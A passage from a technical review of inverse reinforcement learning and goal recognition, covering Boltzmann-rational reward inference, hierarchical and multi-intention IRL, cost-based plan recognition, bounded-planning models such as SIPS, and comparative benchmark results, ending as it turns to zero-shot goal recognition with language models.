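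They tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then inferred the pad's location from the program's behaviour. The error in the inferred location shrank steadily as the assumed model of the player moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated human play.

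The two sets of results are compatible. In each of these experiments, the reward had a single unknown number, such as the location of the pad, so it could not contain large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits best, which Skalse and Abate criticise because it is usually false. An observer can therefore tolerate a somewhat inaccurate model of the agent if they consider only a few simple rewards, but not necessarily if they allow any reward.

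Whether the observer knows about a bias matters more than which bias it is. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated agent looked only a few steps ahead, so it went to a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

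The observer can make a similar mistake about what the agent was able to do. If a short route is locked but the observer thinks it is open, each trip by the long route looks like evidence that the agent dislikes the short one. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), such errors can lead the observer to infer the opposite of the true reward.

### Rewards for agents that plan in parts

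Several methods combine a reward with a hierarchy. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) observe that people often choose among familiar routines. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. If they take the taxi, ordinary IRL would tend to infer that they enjoy taxi rides.

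In their model, the person chooses among sub-policies by Boltzmann rationality. The observer sees only the actions and has to add up all the sequences of sub-policies $o = (o_1, o_2, \ldots)$ that could have produced them:

$$\Pr(\text{path} \mid R) = \sum_{o} \Pr(\text{path} \mid o) \prod_k \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s_k,o_k)\big)}{\sum_{o'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s_k,o')\big)}$$

The fraction takes the place of the selection probability that an AHMM stores in a table. The number of possible sequences can grow exponentially.

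They tested the model on Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another to reach a given target in as few clicks as possible. The reward was −1 for each click and 20 for reaching the target, so the program had to infer only the target. The sub-policies led to the articles that players visited most often, such as "United States" and "Europe", and the model fitted best with about 150 of them. From the first few clicks, the program had to choose between the real target and a random article equally far away. Sub-policies raised the average accuracy from 62% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. This roughly matched an earlier method based on the similarity of the articles' topics, but was less accurate than the best one, which used hand-designed features of the text.

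The gain was larger in a simulation that fitted the model exactly. A taxi driver in a small grid sometimes drove to a familiar cell first, even if it was slightly out of the way. Entering some cells carried no penalty, and the observer had to infer which. With more journeys, ordinary Bayesian IRL gave the true reward a lower probability. When the observer also had to infer the driver's sub-policies, the hierarchical method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55 after five journeys, while the ordinary method gave it less than 0.03.

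Chen and colleagues recover a layered policy and a reward together. They treat the current sub-policy as part of the state and the choice of the next one as part of the action, then apply adversarial training to this larger problem. They still assume that the agent maximises reward apart from some randomness, and they extend this assumption to its choices of sub-policy. The experts were trained programs controlling three simulated robots.

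In the hardest task, a four-legged robot had to push a box aside and enter a room. The learned policy scored 113.9, compared with 116.0 for the expert. Without an extra term that ties each sub-policy to distinctive behaviour, the score was 81.6. These scores measure task performance. The study did not test whether the recovered rewards or sub-policies matched the experts' own.

### Animals whose goals change

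Multi-intention IRL assumes that the agent switches between several reward functions. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, use EM to divide recordings of animal behaviour into stretches with different intentions, and fit a reward to each. They assume that the animal is Boltzmann-rational for whichever reward is active, and that its next intention depends only on the current one. Under an abstract policy, what the agent does next also depends on the state.

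They applied the method to mice that explored a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. For ten thirsty mice, the best fit had two intentions, one leading to the water and the other back to the entrance. The water intention dominated at first, then gave way to the other. The method predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier one in which the reward changes smoothly over time. It also did better with only one intention, so part of its advantage came from the way it fits rewards.

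In another experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters switched which one did once a mouse had learned the correct spout. Zhu and colleagues distinguished three intentions. In "exploitation", the mice mostly stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. In "disengaged" periods, they chose roughly at random after an error and were correct 64% of the time. In "exploration", they tended to switch spouts whether or not the last one had given water, and were correct 56% of the time.

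A policy library could describe the last pattern directly as a habit of alternating. The IRL model can also fit it, because Zhu and colleagues let the reward depend freely on the action and the state, which included the mouse's last three choices and their results. This lets each intention reproduce almost any policy, so a good fit is weak evidence that the mice were maximising anything.

The same applies to PRISM, a newer method from *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026). It keeps Boltzmann rationality within each intention but predicts which intention is active using a small neural network with a memory. It can therefore represent an animal that gives up only after several failures. On held-out recordings from the labyrinth data, PRISM with three intentions reached a log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier method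 that uses only a short, fixed stretch of history. If these are averages per step, as their size implies, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for SWIRL.

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It divided the unlabelled recordings into four phases: approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and staying idle. A reward-free method such as DDO searches for the same kind of structure, but PRISM also returns a reward for each phase. Sheng and colleagues expect such rewards to transfer to environments where actions have different effects. In Villin and colleagues' experiments, rewards learned in a single environment did not transfer reliably.

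## Comparison with inverse planning and cost-based goal recognition

An observer often wants to know only which of a few places a person is heading for, not the person's whole reward function. In inverse planning, the observer infers this by working out which candidate goal would lead a roughly rational planner to act as the person did.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write this as Bayes' rule:

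$$\Pr(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{map}) \;\propto\; \Pr(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{map})\, \Pr(\text{goal} \mid \text{map})$$

Inverse planning uses a planner to compute the first factor on the right, whereas policy recognition takes it from the library. Until the agent reaches the goal, each step has a cost proportional to its length, and the agent chooses its steps by Boltzmann rationality. The observer needs a map and a list of goals, but no recordings of people walking to them. Baker and colleagues contrast this approach with the model of Bui and colleagues, which requires the action probabilities in advance, and with that of Liao and colleagues, which has to learn them from a large set of recordings.

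A map also lets the observer learn from what the agent could have done but didn't. Suppose a wall stands between the agent and two goals, and the agent walks around the end of it. If the wall is solid, this path fits both goals about equally well. But if it has a gap on a short route to goal B, an agent heading for B would probably have gone through the gap, so B becomes less likely.

### How people infer goals

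Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and judged where it was going. The researchers compared these judgments with four models:

- The agent has one fixed goal.
- The agent may switch to another goal after any step.
- The agent may visit one subgoal on the way to its final goal.
- The agent's goal is whatever it moved towards in its latest step. This simple rule ignores the rest of the path.

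In the first experiment, 16 people judged the agent's current goal. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an agent make several journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's output and people's answers.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
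|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goals that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. It failed where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well. In one such case, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B because the agent had earlier gone around a wall instead of through the gap.

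In the third experiment, some agents always passed through the same out-of-the-way cell, wherever they started. People expected them to do so again, and only the subgoal model made the same prediction. The model with one fixed goal predicted the shortest route every time, and the model with changing goals treated each detour as a change of goal that might not happen again.

A subgoal serves some of the same functions as a sub-policy. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's judgments best with β = 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the subgoal model, because it had to treat as noise the movements that subgoals could explain. But an observer who allows enough subgoals can explain any path, including a random one. Baker and colleagues therefore give subgoals a lower prior probability, so that the model infers a subgoal from a repeated large deviation but not from a single small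 one.

These correlations are strong evidence about how people interpret movement in simple mazes, but they aren't evidence that the interpretations are correct, because the researchers designed the paths and told participants that the agents were intelligent aliens.

### Two costs for each goal

Standard inverse planning requires the long-run value of every action in every state for every goal, which is impractical when there are many states. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, need only two numbers for each goal. The first, $c(G,O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches goal $G$ and includes the observed actions $O$ in order. The second, $c(G,\bar O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ without including them all in order. The probability of the observations then depends on the difference:

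$$\Delta_G = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O) \qquad \Pr(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta_G}}$$

If reaching goal $G$ has a higher cost with the observed actions than without them, $\Delta_G$ is positive and the probability is below 0.5. If the cost is higher without them, the probability is above 0.5. Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with the goals' prior probabilities.

An ordinary planner can compute both costs. Ramírez and Geffner add to the description of the world a fact that becomes true only when the agent has carried out all the observed actions in order. The planner then finds the lowest-cost plan that achieves the goal and makes this fact true, and the lowest-cost plan that achieves the goal and leaves it false. As in the method of Höller and colleagues, the planner can fill in actions that the observer missed.

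The formula follows from assuming that a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost, as in Boltzmann rationality, and that only the lowest-cost plan of each kind matters. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that the second assumption is an approximation. If four plans have equal cost and only one includes the observed actions, those actions should have a probability of 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5.

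The main advantage claimed for cost-based goal recognition is that the observer doesn't need a plan library. The observer describes what each action requires and changes, and the planner constructs the plans. This is especially useful when an agent has several goals at once, because a library's plans for the separate goals might not work together, for example if two plans need the same key. In one test, an intruder could combine up to three attacks on computer servers. Each combination was a candidate goal, but nobody had to write a plan for each one.

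The method worked well on six sets of generated problems. With half the actions visible and a planner that found optimal plans, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely. However, when the goal was to spell one of 20 words in blocks, the method took an average of 24 minutes per problem. A faster planner, which stopped at the first plan it found, took 53 seconds but ranked the right word among the most likely in only 54% of cases. Four of the six sets used optimal plans, so we can learn little about people from these results.

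The formula also assumes that actions always have their intended effects and that the observer knows the initial state. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that methods based on dynamic Bayesian networks, such as the AHMM, can handle uncertain actions and noisy sensors. Researchers still use cost-based recognition. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses a closely related version, which compares the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations with the lowest-cost plan overall. It equates optimal plans with the most rational ones.

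### A regular detour

Suppose a person is going to either A or B, and the observer initially considers the two equally likely. The person starts with a detour. It raises the cost of the cheapest route to A from 10 to 14, and to B from 11 to 12. With β = 1, the calculation is:

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route with the detour | 14 | 12 |
| Cheapest route without it | 10 | 11 |
| Cost difference | 4 | 1 |
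| Probability of the detour given the goal | 0.018 | 0.269 |
| Probability of the goal given the detour | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Suppose another observer has recordings of this person, who began 70% of trips to A and 10% of trips to B with this detour. That observer gives A a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. The two observers reach opposite conclusions from the same steps, and the one with the recordings is right about this person.

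Lowering β can never raise the first observer's probability for A above 0.5. To get the right answer here by changing the prior instead, the observer would need a prior probability of about 0.99 for A. It would then also expect A on nearly every trip that starts without the detour.

A subgoal is a better repair. If the detour leads past a coffee machine, the observer can add "A by way of the coffee machine" to the list of goals. If every route for this goal starts with the detour, and the observer expects the person to have this goal on 70% of trips to A, the total probability of A rises to 0.72. But the observer still needs the recordings to get the 70%, because a planner that predicts how a person who wants coffee would walk doesn't predict how often this person wants it.

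### Why a loop raises the probability

*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) gives an example in which a detour that serves no goal makes the observer more certain of the agent's goal, when it should make the observer less certain. An agent walks along an optimal route to one of three goals, and the formula with β = 1 gives that goal a probability of 0.969. The agent then walks in a loop back to the same cell, and the probability rises to 0.984.

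The 1 in the denominator of $1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta_G})$ causes this. Before the loop, the cost difference is 0 for the leading goal and about 4.1 for the next candidate, so their scores are 1/2 and about 1/64, a ratio of 32 to 1. The added 1 halves the leading goal's score but barely changes the other candidate's.

If the loop adds 8 to both cost differences, the exponentials become so large that the added 1 hardly affects either score, and the ratio rises to about 63 to 1. Masters and Sardina prove that the ratio rises whenever wasteful behaviour adds the same cost to every goal and one goal was already ahead.

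Their corrected formula removes the 1 and lowers β as the behaviour becomes less rational:

$$\Pr(G \mid O) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta \Delta_G} \qquad \beta = \left(\max_{G} \frac{c(G)}{c(G,O)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $c(G)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ with no restriction, and the designer chooses η to set how quickly confidence falls. If the observed actions belong to a cheapest plan for at least one goal, β is 1. If they are wasteful for every goal, β falls towards zero and the probabilities even out. With η = 2, the results for the looping agent are:

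| | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| On the direct route | 0.969 | 0.984 |
| After one loop | 0.984 | 0.575 |
| After two loops | 0.984 | 0.430 |
| After nine loops | 0.984 | 0.338 |

The correction also helps when an agent zigzags. At one point on such a path, the original formula gave one goal a probability of 0.98, and a few steps later it gave another goal 0.995. The corrected formula gave them 0.63 and 0.60. An observer who waits for a high probability before acting would no longer act on either.

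However, the correction never changes the order of the goals when their priors are equal. In the example of the regular detour, β falls only to 0.84, because the detour adds little to the route to B. This gives A a probability of 0.07, far below 0.875. Lower confidence would be right if the behaviour fit no pattern, but this person is following a habit that the observer doesn't know about.

Masters and Sardina also use "irrational" in a limited sense, which includes agents whose costs differ from those the observer assumed, such as a person who avoids stairs. A low β therefore indicates that the observer's model may not fit, much as a catch-all policy does in a library.

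Cost-based recognition also differs from a policy library when the agent is only moving from place to place. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, prove that the ranking of goals in this case depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. The lowest-cost route that includes the observed path consists of that path followed by the lowest-cost route from its end to the goal. The observed path has the same cost for every goal, so it cannot change their ranking.

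They present this as a practical advantage, since airport staff could rank the gates a passenger may be heading for from a single sighting, without tracking them through the terminal. But the observer then can't use the passenger's route as evidence. If passengers for one gate usually stop at a particular shop and those for another rarely do, an observer with a library can use the stop to tell them apart, even after they have returned to the same corridor.

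### Agents that plan only a little way ahead

Inverse planning can account for suboptimal behaviour better by modelling the limits of the agent's planning than by lowering β. Boltzmann rationality assumes that the agent in effect knows the value of every action and then chooses with some randomness, but people often make mistakes because they have not thought far enough ahead.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, simulate an agent that works as follows:

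1. It draws a random limit on how many states it will consider. With the settings in most of the tests, the average is 38.
2. It searches from its current state, usually expanding the states that seem to lie on the cheapest way to the goal.
3. When it reaches the limit, it stops searching and carries out the partial plan it has found.
4. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it plans again from there.

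This agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo. In one maze, it wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. It uses its first key to open a door and get closer to the gem without collecting all the keys it needs, and is then stuck. Cost-based recognition assumes that the agent can still reach its goal, so it cannot identify the blue gem as the goal once no plan leads there. An observer who simulates a short search can still identify it, because an agent that wanted the blue gem and looked only a little way ahead might well have opened that door.

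The inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a particle filter. Each sample contains a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, the observer extends only those plans that have run out, then gives more weight to the samples whose plans best match the observation. Plans are hidden variables, as policies are in the AHMM, but a planner constructs them during inference, so the observer does not have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

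The clearest evidence for this model of the agent comes from a small study in which eight people judged the agent's goal in ten recordings, six of which showed suboptimal or failed plans. The correlation with their judgments was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In one recording, the agent turned back to fetch another key. The participants' judgments and SIPS's estimates of the goal quickly changed, but Bayesian IRL's estimates did not, because under Boltzmann noise an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps.

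Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of a path. The last column gives results for a version of Bayesian IRL that was given the test paths in advance to guide its calculations, which would be impossible in live use.

| Task | Number of goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
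| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Network intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the three larger tasks, ordinary Bayesian IRL did badly mainly because it could not finish its calculations. In the maze with keys, it also averaged 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for SIPS. When Bayesian IRL had the paths in advance, it was more accurate than SIPS at this stage in every task. These figures are therefore better evidence that SIPS is fast than that its account of mistakes is correct, especially since the suboptimal paths came from the same kind of simulated agent that SIPS assumes.

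In a separate test on recordings of five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze (33% by chance) and 73% in the block task (20% by chance). This suggests the model is a useful approximation of human planning, at least in puzzles that people have to work out as they go.

Limited search explains a detour that looked promising at first, but not one taken every morning in a familiar building by a person who has had plenty of time to find the shorter route. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list two other limits: the observer chooses from a finite set of goals, and the model treats each goal as final instead of as part of a hierarchy.

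### Beliefs, new goals and unknown limits

Later work has extended this approach in several ways, including by inferring what the agent believes as well as what it wants. A person who walks up to a locked door may think it is open. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the simulated agent plans from the state it believes it is in, and the observer infers the goal and the beliefs together. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) uses SIPS to infer both. Its observer is also trying to learn something, and uses the inferred goals and beliefs to estimate the cost of learning by watching each of the other agents.

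*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents a demonstrator's goal as a short program instead of choosing it from a fixed list. The program can specify subgoals, the order of the steps and constraints on positions. The observer tests each program by working out how a planner with limited rationality, in both its choice of steps and its movements, would carry it out. Such a program is closer to a policy hierarchy than a single destination is, because it describes how the task breaks down into parts.

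The observer also has to decide which parts of the agent's mind to model. The agent's goal may be enough to answer one question, while another may also require its beliefs. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this choice by proposing a model of the agent, using it for inverse planning and adjusting it as needed.

An observer who does not know how far ahead the agent plans must infer that too. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated agents that pay to reveal rewards in a branching tree before choosing a path through it. The observer has to infer how far ahead an agent looks and how many revealed rewards it can remember.

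Some environments reveal these limits much better than others, and Dubey and colleagues found no environment that was best for every purpose. In a straight corridor with one exit, for example, someone who thinks two steps ahead walks the same way as someone who thinks ten steps ahead. An observer who cannot change the layout may be unable to tell a person who plans only a few steps ahead from one with a different goal.

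### What the observer must know, and what happens with a new goal

In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered (2021) identify 20 assumptions that researchers make when they recognise goals with a model of the world instead of a plan library. Unless they state otherwise, researchers usually assume that the agent pursues one unchanging goal, that its choices are sensitive to cost, and that the agent and the observer have the same model of the world, including the costs. In the work that Masters and Vered compared, only Baker's group explicitly allowed the goal to change.

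Masters and Vered also found that researchers use "rational" both for agents that always act optimally and for agents that only tend to prefer lower-cost plans. In either case, researchers usually judge the agent by the observer's costs instead of the agent's own.

A planner therefore replaces one kind of prior knowledge with another:

| Approach | What the observer needs beforehand | What the observer can predict for a goal that nobody has pursued before |
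|---|---|---|
| Policy library | Policies with their selection and stopping probabilities | Nothing specific, until somebody adds a policy |
| Inverse planning | Goals, a map, costs and β | Every step of a roughly rational agent |
| Cost-based recognition | Goals, the effects and costs of actions, and β | How well the observed actions fit the goal |
| Inverse planning with limited search | Goals, the effects and costs of actions, and a model of how the agent searches | Partial plans, including some that fail |

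Suppose that a new meeting room, C, opens near the start of the regular detour. Two routes to C are equally short, and no route is shorter. Only one of them starts with the detour, so the cost difference for C is 0. An observer who uses the formula can add C to the list of goals at once. If the three goals have equal priors and the person starts with the detour, the probabilities are 0.64 for C, 0.34 for B and 0.02 for A.

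An observer whose library covers only A and B would give A a probability of 0.875 even if the person was on the way to C. But this observer knows about the coffee habit, which the formula leaves out. Even with C on the list, the formula gives A far too little probability.

Both observers will assign the trip to A or B if C is not on their lists. Methods that construct goals, such as *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, can in principle infer goals that are not on a list, but only those that their programs can express.

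An observer can also combine the two kinds of knowledge by starting with the planner's probabilities and giving recordings more weight as they accumulate. Suppose the observer gives the planner's prediction for each goal the same weight as ten recorded trips. With no recordings, an observer who sees the agent take the detour gives A a probability of 0.06. After ten recorded trips to each goal, with detours on seven of the trips to A and one of the trips to B, that probability is 0.66. After a hundred trips to each at the same rates, it is 0.85. In a new room with no recordings, the observer can still use the planner's prediction.

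## Tests on suboptimal and biased behaviour

In the example of the regular detour, an observer with recordings of the person did better than one who reasoned from costs. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) tested this advantage on simulated agents. For each candidate goal, its method learns a policy from recordings of agents pursuing that goal. It then compares a new agent's actions with those each policy predicts, and chooses the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error.

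The policies were learned in three ways. Behavioural cloning fits a neural network directly to the recorded actions, without a reward. GAIL uses the adversarial training described earlier for Option-GAIL, but without a hierarchy. AIRL, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, learns a reward function together with a policy, but the observer uses only the policy.

### Recognisers trained on reward

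Elhadad and colleagues compared these policies with two recognisers that use no recordings of the agent. The first, GRAQL, comes from *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022). For each goal, a program practises in the environment, receiving a reward of 100 for reaching that goal and nothing otherwise, and learns a long-run value for every action in every state. The observer converts these values into a policy that favours higher-valued actions, and measures how far the agent's actions are from it. The second, DRACO, comes from *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*. It also trains on reward but uses neural networks, so it can handle continuous movements such as those of a robot arm.

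Both studies measure recognition by F1, which combines precision and recall. For a given goal, precision is how often the observer is right when it names that goal, and recall is the share of trips to that goal that it recognises.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an agent makes ten trips to each of two goals, A and B, and the observer always answers A. For A, the precision is 0.5 and the recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. For B, F1 is 0, so the average is 0.33. An observer who tossed a coin would average about 0.5.

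Amado and colleagues had already found that wasted steps could worsen GRAQL's results. They used ten problems in each of three tasks: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and moving through a grid. When the agents followed optimal plans, GRAQL did better on average than Ramírez and Geffner's cost-based method in all three tasks. They then made each agent take two wasteful steps, which typically took two more steps to undo. With half of the actions visible, GRAQL's F1 in the blocks task fell from 1.00 to 0.40, while the cost-based method's rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

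Another version of GRAQL, which sums the values of the observed actions, fell only from 1.00 to 0.90 in the same test, so part of the weakness came from how GRAQL compared the actions with the policies. Elhadad and colleagues used the version that fell further as their baseline.

### A preference among equally short routes

In the first GRAIL experiment, the agent starts in the middle of the west side of a small room, and the goals are in the north-east and south-east corners. It always reaches the north-east corner by going north and then east, and the south-east corner by going east and then south. Each corner has several equally short routes, so the agent acts optimally but has a consistent preference.

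The observer saw the first 20% to 40% of each path. All three kinds of learned policy achieved an F1 of 1.00, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which is no better than chance. The recordings showed that this agent never starts east when going to the north-east corner. GRAQL did not have this information, and a start to the east fits a short route to either corner.

However, the assumption of optimality cannot fully explain GRAQL's low score. An agent that starts north is moving away from the south-east corner, so a cost-based recogniser could identify the agent's goal at once. It would have to guess only when the agent started east, which would give an average F1 of about 0.73. GRAQL probably did worse because it had mostly explored routes that start east during training, which gave it a bias towards those routes that the agent did not have.

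The test was also easy for the learned policies, since the same fixed rule produced the seven training recordings and three test recordings for each goal. It confirms that an observer can use a known preference to tell goals apart, but does not show how well the method would work for a person whose preference varies from day to day.

### Inefficient and optimal movement

In the next experiment, Elhadad and colleagues added unnecessary turns before the agent's actions without changing its path through the grid. They also tested agents that moved optimally. The table gives the average F1 when the observer saw 30% of the recording.

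| Movement | Goals | GRAQL | Cloned policies | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Inefficient | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Inefficient | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Optimal | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Optimal | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The observer also saw 10% and 20% of the recordings, which makes nine conditions for each kind of movement. When the agent moved inefficiently, cloned policies beat GRAQL in seven of the nine conditions, tied in one and lost in one. GRAQL won in all nine when the agent moved optimally.

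A correct assumption about the agent can therefore make up for a lack of recordings. The cloned policies had only seven recordings for each goal, while GRAQL's program had about 200,000 practice runs. That practice helped when the agent behaved like the program. But GAIL and AIRL, which learn from recordings, both beat GRAQL on optimal movement when there were six goals.

The difference in any one condition is uncertain because each average comes from ten runs. For inefficient movement with six goals, the 95% confidence interval is 0.71 to 0.96 for cloned policies and 0.38 to 0.76 for GRAQL. The consistent pattern across conditions is stronger evidence than any single comparison. However, the conditions are not independent, since they differ partly in how much of a recording the observer saw.

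The AIRL results also allow a limited comparison between reward-free policies and inverse reinforcement learning. Cloned policies did better than AIRL in seven of the nine conditions with inefficient movement, but AIRL did better in six of the nine with optimal movement. However, the environment stayed the same between training and testing, so the experiment did not test whether AIRL's reward function helps predict behaviour after a change, such as a locked door.

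Elhadad and colleagues also simulated a robot arm reaching for one of four targets. They added random noise to the arm's actions and showed the observer only the first 2% of each movement. Cloned policies again did best, with an F1 up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's. These policies were trained on 150 recordings for each goal, produced in the same way as the 50 test recordings.

All of these agents were simulated, and the researchers designed their inefficiencies. The observer also knew every candidate goal, and there were at most six. The policies had a single level, so the tests did not cover recognising sub-policies.

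### How people recognise a robot arm's goal

In an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush, which Berkovitz reported in 2018, thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two goals at the same distance from it, and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which one. The arm followed 14 trajectories, seven to each goal, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve. Each person saw all 14 in random order.

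For each goal, people responded fastest to the trajectory that stayed furthest from the wrong goal. This was the straight line for one goal, but the least efficient of the seven trajectories for the other. People responded most slowly when a trajectory began like one leading to the wrong goal.

Treger and Kaminka (2022), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, asked why people would hesitate when the trajectory they were watching overlapped with one they were not. They suggest that people soon learned to expect curved movements, in effect building a plan library during the experiment. To test this, they simulated the 14 trajectories and found the point at which each algorithm settled on the correct goal. They then compared these points with people's average response times using R², the share of the variation in response times explained by a straight-line fit to the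 algorithm's results.

| Algorithm | R² |
|---|---|
| A formula for how clearly a movement shows its goal | 0.05 |
| Three cost-based algorithms, with identical results | 0.39 |
| Plan library combined with costs, all trajectories in the library | 0.69 |
| Plan library combined with costs, observed trajectory left out | 0.80 |

The cost-based algorithms included those of Ramírez and Geffner and of Masters and Sardina. Even the value of 0.39 overstates how well these algorithms did, because it fell to 0.09 when trajectories to one of the goals were considered separately. The algorithms recognised that goal early on every trajectory, while people's response times varied.

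The combined method gives a known trajectory a score of 1 if the observed movement matches its beginning. Otherwise, it builds a route that follows the observed movement, joins the known trajectory at the nearest point, and then takes the lowest-cost way to the goal. The score is the cost of the lowest-cost direct route divided by the cost of the route it built. Each goal gets the score of its best trajectory, and the method rescales the go‌als' scores to add up to 1.

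For example, suppose the minimum cost of a direct route to either goal is 10. The arm's movement so far has a cost of 4, and joining the nearest known trajectory adds 1 for either goal. Finishing adds 7 for goal A and 11 for goal B. The scores are 10/12 for A and 10/16 for B, so A has a probability of 0.57. If the movement instead matches the beginning of a known trajectory to each goal, both scores are 1 and both probabilities are 0.5. The method therefore favours neither goal where the trajectories overlap, and people also hesitated there.

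Treger and Kaminka also tested smaller libraries on nearly 800 generated problems. They gave the method ten, six or three randomly chosen trajectories, always leaving out the one it had to recognise. Its results still correlated with people's response times at every library size, with p-values below 0.0001. An incomplete library can therefore be useful if the observer can fall back on costs.

These tests measured how closely the method resembled people, not how well it recognised goals. When the library lacked the observed trajectory, the cost-based algorithms settled on the correct goal soonest, followed by the combined method and then a method that used only the library.

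The explanation that people built a library also needs a more direct test. The response times are averages over people who saw a trajectory early in the experiment and people who saw it late. If Treger and Kaminka are right, overlaps should cause less hesitation in a person's first few trials, before they have seen many trajectories. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one task, and that any library-based method would probably have done as well if given the complete library.

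### Benchmarks that inherit a planner's habits

Researchers usually test goal recognisers on plans written by a planning program, and these plans reflect the program's biases. For example, the program may always build the same stack of blocks in the same order, even when other orders are equally good. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* traces this bias to the standard collections of test problems, including the one Ramírez and Geffner introduced.

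To reduce the bias, the study generated five different plans for each goal and hid some of the actions. It then tested a recogniser that ranks goals by the share of their landmarks observed so far, where landmarks are steps that every plan for a goal must include. In one blocks problem with half of the actions visible, the recogniser identified the correct goal for only one of the five plans.

The study's main measure counts a goal as recognised only if the recogniser succeeds on a required number of the five plans. The table shows the resulting precision.

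| Actions visible | At least 1 of 5 plans | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The recogniser's success clearly depends on which plan the agent follows, especially when many actions are hidden. However, part of the drop comes from requiring the recogniser to be right on all five plans. A recogniser that was right 80% of the time, independently for each plan, would be right on all five only 33% of the time. The figures therefore do not show how much of the drop comes from the bias in the older collections.

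The new problems also come from a planner that looks for optimal plans. They test whether a recogniser can handle different efficient ways of reaching a goal, but do not include a person's wasteful habits or mistakes.

### Language models without training

A large language model can attempt goal recognition without a policy library or a planner, using what it has learned from text. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models without giving them examples or special training. Each model received a description of the possible actions, the starting situation, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. It was asked to give each goal a probability and then explain its answer.

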